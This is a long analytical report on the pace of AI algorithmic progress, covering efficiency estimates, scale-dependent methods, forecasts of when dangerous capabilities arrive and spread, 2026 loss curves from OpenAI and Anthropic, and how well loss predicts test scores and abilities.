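Controlled experiments give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han paired each year's openly published model recipe with every year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on each pair. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text was worth 12× the compute and better model recipes 3.7×. Together they were worth about 15×, rather than the 44× that multiplying them would give. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar shortfall, with a set of improvements giving 7.9× in combination instead of the 21.7× expected from multiplying their separate gains. Multiplying the gains claimed for separate inventions therefore overstates progress.

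Price data also provide evidence of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year, and attributes about 3× a year to better methods after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for better methods as 3.22×, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this agrees well with the 2024 estimate and with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the price data measure the cost of running models and the 2024 estimate measures the compute for training them.

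| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given score on many tests | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Least compute yet used to match an existing capability | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small controlled runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
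| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, net of hardware prices | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Epoch AI's guess is high partly because it covers post-training, which the other estimates mostly miss for lack of public data. Its writer treats the figure as tentative and notes that 10× a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart. That is awkward because the two models' designs are not very different. Better data could explain part of the gain, as could distillation, since the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute.

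The experiments are better controlled than the observational studies, but a 10¹⁹ FLOP run is one ten-millionth the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. For the largest developers, 3× is a cautious figure and 10× is a reasonable high one.

### Methods that work better in large runs

The size of the run matters because many methods are scale-dependent, meaning that they save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. Let f(C) be the factor by which a new method cuts a training budget of C, so that a model trained the new way with compute C/f(C) matches a model trained the old way with C. For a scale-independent method, f(C) is the same at every budget, but for a scale-dependent one it grows with C, so no single number describes the saving.

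*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this on the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers, the design behind today's models. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. The researchers trained small versions of both designs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

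They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers gives a 352× gain, the switch from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's gives 3.7×, and all the scale-independent improvements together give only 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be just 20×. The large figures are uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond that.

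Any single rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose that developers invent nothing new and keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer in ever larger runs. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× relative to dense transformers. The advantage over dense transformers may not be constant, however. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, cites two studies in which it also grows with compute.

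*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme formula to show what can go wrong. Economists usually write capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, so doubling either one doubles capability. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

Under this formula, better methods raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. Once A exceeds T, further improvements have no effect until training runs grow, and doubling T quadruples capability.

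The amount this distorts a yearly figure depends on how long one waits before measuring. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the apparent gain is about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5×. The difference between the two gains is modest because training compute grew only threefold from the 2025 model to the 2026 model.

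The gap between efficiency gains at growing and fixed levels of compute widens over longer periods. Using figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study, Forethought estimates that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the actual path of growing compute, but about every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. A leading developer's year-to-year figure is therefore fairly safe to use for that developer, while a long historical average overstates the gains for someone using a small, fixed amount of compute.

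### How much sooner a capability arrives

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once effective compute reaches R times its present level. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and efficiency by a factor of a, effective compute grows by a factor of ga a year.

1. After t years, effective compute has grown by (ga)^t. It reaches R when t = ln R / ln(ga).
2. A one-time improvement multiplies effective compute by m at once. The capability now appears when m(ga)^t = R, which gives t = (ln R − ln m) / ln(ga).
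3. The difference between the two dates is

time saved = ln m / ln(ga)

The result does not depend on the target R, so a one-time gain brings every later capability forward by the same amount of time. If compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, a fourfold gain saves ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years, or about 6.7 months. The Chinchilla paper's printed formula implies a fourfold gain. The corrected formula implies a twofold gain, which saves 3.3 months.

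With compute growing at the current 5× a year, the results are:

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Time saved by a 2× gain | By a 4× gain | By a 10× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 12.0 months |
| 3× | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 10× | 2.1 months | 4.3 months | 7.1 months |
| 50× | 1.5 months | 3.0 months | 5.0 months |

A given gain saves less time when progress is faster, because ordinary growth would have supplied the same improvement sooner. For example, without the 1.4× a year that comes from longer training runs, compute would grow about 3.6× a year, and with a at 3, a fourfold gain would save 7.0 months instead of 6.1. The table also assumes that the gain comes on top of the usual rate. Estimates of a are averages that already include past jumps such as Chinchilla, so a forecaster who adds a jump of ordinary size to the trend counts it twice.

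A lasting rise in a has a different effect, because the time it saves keeps growing. If efficiency starts to grow by a factor a′ each year instead of a, the capability arrives earlier by

ln R × (1/ln(ga) − 1/ln(ga′))

If g = 5 and the efficiency gain rises from 3× to 10× a year, a capability that needs 100 times today's effective compute arrives 6.3 months sooner, and one that needs 10,000 times arrives 12.6 months sooner. It therefore matters whether the sudden fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

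The same arithmetic shows how misleading a forecast from hardware can be. Here is the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute, depending on what the forecaster counts:

| What the forecast includes | Yearly growth | Time to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 17.3 years |
| Total training compute | 5× | 4.3 years |
| Compute and a 3× efficiency gain | 15× | 2.6 years |
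| Compute and a 10× efficiency gain | 50× | 1.8 years |

Leaving out higher spending causes by far the largest error. But even a forecaster who knows exactly how fast training runs are growing will predict dangerous capabilities 1.7 to 2.5 years too late if they ignore better methods.

Scale-dependent methods complicate these calculations because they make a depend on g. If training runs stop growing, methods that help only in larger runs stop delivering further gains, so a falls too. A new method's m also varies with the size of the run. The formula works best for a leading developer over a year or two, and it assumes that a given level of effective compute reliably produces a given capability.

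### Who gets the capability, and when

Pilz et al. distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. A given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, which helps those with the largest budgets too (the performance effect).

They illustrate this with three groups: large investors at the frontier, secondary companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little. At first, none can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gains X first, then the secondary company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has moved on to something more powerful. If X is dangerous, only a few companies that a government can identify will have it at first, but it will later spread to people the government cannot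 easily monitor.

The timing formula gives a rough idea of how long that takes. If a group has a hundredth of the leader's budget when the leader first reaches X, and never increases its spending, cheaper chips and better methods have to close the whole gap. This takes ln 100 / ln(1.49a) years, which is 3.1 years if efficiency grows 3× a year and 1.7 years if it grows 10×. At the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured in small runs, it is 5.4 years. In the 3.1-year case, the leader's effective compute grows about 4,000-fold over the same period if its training compute keeps growing 5× a year.

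Publishing a new method shortens this interval. If a is 3, a fourfold gain that everyone can use brings the capability forward by 6.1 months for the leader and 11.1 months for the group with the fixed budget, because the group's slower growth means the same gain saves it more time. The interval in which only the leader has the capability therefore shrinks by five months. If the leader keeps the method secret, only the leader gets the capability sooner, and the interval grows by 6.1 months. Methods that yield larger gains at larger scale also favor the leader, since a group with small training runs would get less than the full fourfold gain.

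The example assumes equal access to new methods, constant budgets, and that everyone trains their own models. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Leaders continue to raise their spending quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Leaders also publish less than they used to. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that secrecy could considerably slow how quickly smaller developers catch up, but that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

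Capabilities also spread faster when a developer releases a model's parameters or someone steals them, because others then get the capability at once, without a training run. Distillation from a model that already has the capability also speeds up the spread. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation does not advance the frontier, since someone must train the stronger model first, but it is one reason why rates for catching up, such as MIRI's, can be much higher than the rate at which leaders improve. At 60× a year, the group with a hundredth of the budget would be only about a year behind.

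Defenders can use this interval. If the leader's model is good at breaking into computers, the leader can use it to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models of the same kind become common. Pilz and his co-authors doubt that this works in every field. In biology, a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a worse one. The leader also has to know that its model has the capability, and without rigorous testing it may learn this only after release.

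### The 2022 dispute over Chinchilla

After DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, forecasters disagreed about whether to expect advanced AI earlier or later than they had previously thought. The LessWrong post *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) collected arguments for both views.

The argument that dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner is that developers had been wasting compute and could now stop. Nardo estimated that Google spent about $12 million training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and that $9 million of this was unnecessary. Avoiding that waste would be a fourfold saving. The correction to the formula would make the saving smaller, but the argument is sound. At the growth rates of the time, roughly 4× a year for compute and 3× for methods, the saving was equivalent to between three and seven months of progress.

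One argument that dangerous capabilities would arrive later compares the two scaling laws. For most very large models, the Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss than Kaplan's does, so future models looked less promising. Nardo was rightly wary of this comparison, because Kaplan's formula predicts that loss falls toward zero as models and datasets grow, which is impossible. Anyone who had extrapolated Kaplan's curve that far needed to correct their forecast, but the losses it predicted had never been achievable.

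The need for more text was a more serious reason to expect delay. With compute growing 5× a year, Kaplan's recipe calls for about 1.5 times as much text each year, and Chinchilla's for about 2.2 times. Nardo calculated that if only 3.2 trillion tokens were available, developers would run out in May 2025 on the existing trend and in December 2023 with the Chinchilla recipe. The logic is correct, but the limit was far too low. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, as estimated by the 6ND rule. Scarcity was also probably not why developers had used so little text before 2022, since they had generally not yet used all the text they had collected. The data requirement was therefore a constraint, but it did not cancel the saving when developers first adopted the Chinchilla recipe.

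Nardo used the same fact to give another reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner. Models need far more text than human brains do, so there is probably room to learn more from each token. People replying to the post objected that knowing about a weakness is different from knowing how to fix it, and that research can stall for years. One added that each large improvement leaves one fewer to find. These were fair objections in 2022, but later evidence favors Nardo. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text brought more than three times the efficiency gain of better model recipes, although much of that gain came from choosing text well, which may matter less for large models.

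Although the Chinchilla recipe made training more efficient, it implied a later date in part of "biological anchors", a forecast of transformative AI by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That part assumes that transformative AI will need a model that takes about as much compute to run as a human brain, which fixes the number of parameters, and then estimates the compute needed to train it. Cotra's central assumption was that training data grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so training compute grows as the power 1.8. Under the Chinchilla recipe, data grows in direct proportion to parameters, so compute grows as their square. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of 2022, this raises the training requirement by a factor of 100,000^0.2, or tenfold. If effective compute grows 12× a year (4× multiplied by 3×), a tenfold increase takes about 11 months, so the forecast moves later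 by about that much.

This is a poor reason to expect a delay, because it comes from keeping the forecast's number of parameters fixed. Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher, so a given level of ability needs fewer parameters than people had thought. With the same number of parameters, the forecast now describes a more capable model than it originally did. The forecast also gave substantial weight to the possibility that data grows in proportion to parameters, so the true adjustment was smaller than tenfold.

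The assumed rate of algorithmic progress caused a much larger error. Cotra's original median date was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve.

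## Telling a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration

A one-time jump lifts capability above its old trend, after which growth returns to its old rate. A lasting acceleration raises the rate itself. Suppose a capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks) stands at K and has been rising by s points a year. After t more years the score will be

- K + st + J after a jump of J points
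- K + s′t after an acceleration to s′ points a year

The lead over the old trend and the time saved in the timing formula both stay fixed after a one-time jump but keep growing after a lasting acceleration. The two can be hard to tell apart at first because a developer may spread a set of improvements over several models, which makes a jump look like an acceleration until the last of those models appears.

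Whether progress has jumped once or accelerated lastingly determines how quickly safety reviews must be done. Suppose a team needs three months to review a model and must review one each time the index rises by 5 points. At 15 points a year, a review is due every four months, which leaves a month to spare. A one-time jump of 5 points adds one review, and the team can catch up within a year by using the spare months. If growth doubles to 30 points a year, a review is due every two months. After a year the team has finished four of the six reviews, and it will keep falling behind until it works faster or gets help.

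More models will eventually settle which pattern it is, but other data could settle it sooner. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training compute instead of date. If recent models lie on the old curve, OpenAI lowered its loss by using more compute, and it can repeat that only as fast as it can add chips or lengthen its runs. If they lie below the curve, its methods improved. Davidson's test, which applies new methods to an old compute budget, would also show whether methods improved. Separate curves for each company would also help, since one company's recovery from a weak period should not appear in its competitors' results.

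### Capability indices and the reasoning models of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster that October. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. In both analyses, Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024.

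Epoch AI's scores for some of the record-setting models show how uneven the growth was:

| Model | Date | ECI score | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 13 |

The best score rose clearly faster in 2024 and 2025 (28 points) than in 2022 and 2023 (about 17 points). But it almost stopped rising for a year after GPT-4, then rose 15 points in eight months, and after that rose about 13 points a year. Five of those 15 points came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, before the reasoning models.

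The 2024 break therefore looks like a jump followed by a moderately faster rate. How much faster depends on the earlier period used for comparison. The rate in 2025 was about one and a half times the average for 2022 and 2023, but no higher than the rate between GLaM and GPT-4. That early rate is very uncertain, because GLaM's score could be anywhere from 89 to 116.

Some of the extra speed may also run out. Reinforcement learning used little compute before 2024, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute and the ratio between them grew tenfold each year, reinforcement learning would catch up in two years. After that, developers could keep increasing it at the same pace only by taking compute away from pretraining.

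### OpenAI's loss since 2022

OpenAI's loss data covers only pretraining. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 base models (models before post-training), going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

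Cotra and Denain got the rates of 0.022 and 0.156 a year by fitting two straight lines to this data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The lines meet at a bend in February 2026. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months after the bend, compared with 0.088 in the four years before it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the new rate at four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the trend.

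This kind of fit cannot distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. Its four parameters are a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend, so it has no way to represent a sudden drop in loss. If the loss fell in one large step, or in several close together, the fit would still show a steep second line.

The losses of individual models suggest that one-time jumps contributed to the recent fall in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. Part of the recent fall therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to the level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

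The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz worries that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. At a loss of 0.8, for example, 5 percent fewer tokens would add about 0.04 to that loss, enough to hide nearly two years of progress at the old rate. That could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but a change made in 2024 cannot explain a fall in 2026.

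The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the whole shape of the curve might be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The sample is also all code, so training on more code could lower this loss without improving the model equally at everything else. Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the places where developers may still find gains.

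### Why loss changed course and the indices did not

If pretraining suddenly improved several times faster, capability indices should rise faster too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, score public models on a second index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). According to Techkoll, METR finds no break in either ECI or MCI when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

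Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on December 5, 2026. They think models differ in how much their answers improve when they can use more output tokens to reason at length. Progress at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Models can use output tokens flexibly in both ECI and MCI, so both measures reflect this progress as well as better pretraining. The researchers think the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

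The explanation fits the period before 2026 well. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 126 to 152 with almost no change in loss. But if pretraining began to contribute much more in 2026 and the indices kept rising at the same rate, gains from longer reasoning must have coincidentally slowed at about the same time. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reasoning to pretraining. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

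Whatever the explanation, the steady indices are a reason not to assume a sevenfold acceleration when forecasting dangerous capabilities. The fall in loss may still affect the indices later, as developers add more reinforcement learning to the stronger base models.

### A backlog of research and compute

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that mostly public information explains the fall in loss. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it had solved its pretraining problems, it could combine all the methods it had accumulated and then scale up in a few quick steps. gw estimates that five to six months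 passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That was enough time for another large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest ones take three to four months.

If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, a two-year backlog of missed growth amounts to 25 times the compute and 9 times the efficiency, or 225 times the effective compute. A developer that used all of this at once would only return to where steady growth would have put it, but reviewers would face two years of progress within a few months.

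If gw is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly. On the fitted lines, OpenAI's loss has dropped by an average of about 0.043 a year since 2022, counting both the slow years and the fast months. A company that has finished catching up should return to roughly that rate. If 0.156 a year is the lasting rate instead, the two forecasts will differ by almost 0.06 after six months, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. One or two more large models could therefore be enough to tell which forecast is right, provided that OpenAI measures them in the same way. The unreleased internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the drop in loss had not ended by November.

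The backlog explanation rests on an executive's description of one model and on outsiders' guesses about when OpenAI trained the others. gw calls it the null hypothesis but does not claim it is certain. The backlog explanation accounts for both the flat years and the steep months, which faster research in 2026 alone does not.

### The shape of Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026, which allows a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

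Anthropic had no long flat period and its bend is milder, which supports gw's account of the size of OpenAI's bend. But OpenAI's backlog cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also started falling faster. Either Anthropic had a smaller backlog of its own, or something made pretraining progress faster at both companies.

The heights of the two curves are not comparable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, the first model's loss is 1.0 per token and the second's is 0.75. Anthropic's finer splitting would therefore make its models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim warns. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the different tokenizers, but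 the companies also measured loss on different texts, and it would not correct for differences in how hard those texts are to predict.

The shape of the curve is more informative. If a developer uses the same tokenizer and test text throughout, choosing a different tokenizer for the whole series would multiply the early and late slopes by about the same number, so the date of a bend and the ratio between the slopes would stay roughly the same. Different texts can still give different ratios, so the comparison shows only that OpenAI's bend is sharper, not exactly how much sharper.

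### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR concluded that AI probably drove much of the increase, but it had no decisive evidence.

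Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to prevent other developers from learning confidential information. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

The best argument for AI as the cause is that progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses this to examine a feedback loop with three stages:

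1. More capable models do more research work.
2. The additional work increases total research effort, unless a shortage of compute for experiments holds it back.
3. The greater effort produces still more capable models.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to think. The amount of research work done by AI at Anthropic rose quickly, while capability rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. If extra research work were useless without faster growth in compute, progress could not have doubled as it did. But a shortage of compute might still cap progress at several times today's pace, and some methods may only work in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

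The third stage concerns how much progress a given research effort yields. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Davidson points out that if AI didn't cause the speedup, progress must have become easier for other reasons, unless Anthropic's hiring or its compute for experiments also grew much faster. Overall, he thinks the evidence favors progress that keeps accelerating, though he adds that it "could still go either way".

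If the feedback loop is strong enough that each round of improvement makes the next one faster, the rate of progress keeps rising, and a straight line with a steeper slope will eventually be too low. If the loop is weaker, AI can speed up research considerably without this continued acceleration. A single 1.9-fold increase fits both possibilities.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them has not settled the matter. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. The survey gave little evidence either way, METR found, because it had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse. People also find it hard to answer such questions accurately, as METR's earlier research had shown. METR also criticized Anthropic's argument because it overlooked the possibility that AI could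 speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

### One speedup at each company

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still running, offers a different explanation of Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes the industry's 2024 speedup to OpenAI, whose rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, and its progress has been close to a straight line since. Each company has sped up only once, so the best overall score is not improving four times as fast as before 2024.

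On this view, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because the agents were not yet good enough. If a similar speedup a year later has the same cause, AI research assistants are not needed to explain it.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown about 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times. Their combined growth rate rises toward 10 times a year as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company grows any faster. Similarly, an index that tracks the best model can steepen when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead, even if no company's research has just sped up.

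nostalgebraist's explanation makes further doublings less likely, but it does not make the existing one temporary. A company that doubles its rate of progress once and keeps the new rate has undergone a lasting acceleration. The explanation is also hard to test with loss data. Since large-scale reinforcement learning barely changes loss, as Kaplan also reports, a speedup from this source would leave little trace in Anthropic's loss curve. The faster fall in 2026, if it is real, probably needs another cause.

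In another LessWrong thread, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's AECI graph with separate trends for different groups of models. One version leaves out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. It fits the data well with a jump when the larger Mythos models appeared and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. METR had argued that the change was not just a jump, and dprkay agrees that the slope also changed. Both versions show an acceleration, but its size depends on which models are included.

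### How much of the acceleration is likely to last

The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss is best treated as mostly a one-time jump, because the loss had been flat for years beforehand, Anthropic's curve is milder, and neither capability index sped up at the same time. Still, the loss seems likely to keep falling by more than 0.022 a year, since that rate comes from a period when OpenAI was struggling with pretraining.

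The capability indices give stronger evidence of a lasting change. ECI kept rising at its faster rate after the 2024 surge, and Anthropic's faster progress had lasted about a year when METR assessed it. A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic's rate of progress increased by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, though it is unclear how much of this comes from AI doing research and how much from the spread of reinforcement learning. Showing that the rate is still rising would require data from later models.

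A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic almost 11 months ahead of its old trend. If its progress returned to the old rate now, later capabilities would still arrive that much sooner. If the faster rate lasted another year, they would arrive nearly 22 months sooner.

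## How well compute and loss predict dangerous capabilities

The timing estimates above assume that a model trained to a given loss, or with a given amount of effective compute, will have a given ability. Predicting whether a planned training run will lead to a dangerous capability takes three steps: predicting what loss the run will reach, how a model with that loss will score on tests, and what people could do with a model that scores that well. Developers can usually predict loss accurately, average test scores fairly well, and individual abilities much less well. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the amount of harm from a test score.

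### From compute to loss

A developer that keeps its methods fixed can predict the loss of a large model by training a series of much smaller ones and fitting the loss formula to their results. This works even when training is far from compute-optimal. Researchers used 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the compute-optimal amount of data. Predictions can also extend to new training text. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found that pooling results from several datasets can predict the outcome on a new one better than fitting a separate law for it.

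New methods cause larger errors. Under the Chinchilla formula, excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.178. If a developer's methods improve by the equivalent of three times the compute, its excess loss will therefore be about 18 percent lower than the old curve predicts. The developer can correct for this by repeating the small runs with the new methods, but an outsider who knows only the training compute cannot. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's December article, he now considers total training compute a far worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss, because better methods have driven so much of the recent growth.

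### From loss to test scores

Before a model undergoes reinforcement learning, its loss is a good guide to its general ability. Researchers have found that models with the same pretraining loss do about equally well on a range of tasks, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Other researchers used results from smaller training runs to predict the average error on 17 tasks for models trained with over 20 times as much compute.

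Performance on single tasks is harder to predict. One team trained small models using 1 percent of the compute of two target models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The team used the small models to predict each target's loss on a task, and then its accuracy from that loss. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. A 2025 review of published data found that scores followed a predictable curve in only 39 percent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the curve completely.

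Loss can be a poor guide to test scores partly because it measures how much probability a model gives the right answer, while most tests only record whether the model ranked that answer first. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on nine of them and 0.001 on the last, so its average loss is 1.15. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight questions and 0.3 on the other two, where it gives a wrong answer a higher probability. Its average loss is only 0.65, although it gets one fewer question right, because the first model's single confident mistake raises the loss more than the second model's two hesitant ones. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity will not always select the more accurate one.

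### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Two 2022 papers argued that some abilities appear too suddenly to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al.) used three-digit addition as an example. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent, even though loss fell smoothly with size. Ganguli's team thought this combination made the harms of a new model especially hard to anticipate, since developers could be confident that a larger model would be better without knowing what it would be able to do.

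In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring creates most of the sudden jumps in measured ability. On BIG-bench, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Giving partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits made the sudden improvement gradual.

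The effect is easy to reproduce with arithmetic. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every step right, and its chance of success on each step is p, whatever happened on the others. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

| Success per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a ten-step task, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 95 percent raises success on the whole task from 11 to 60 percent. The average loss per step falls from 0.22 to 0.05. The chance of completing the task is e raised to the power of −10 times that loss, so a smooth fall in loss produces a steep rise in the score.

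The jump still matters despite this explanation, because someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs every essential step to work. The all-or-nothing score is therefore the relevant one for many dangerous tasks. The practical lesson of the 2023 paper is that testers who want early warning should score the steps separately, because a model that completes 11 percent of ten-step tasks may be close to completing most of them.

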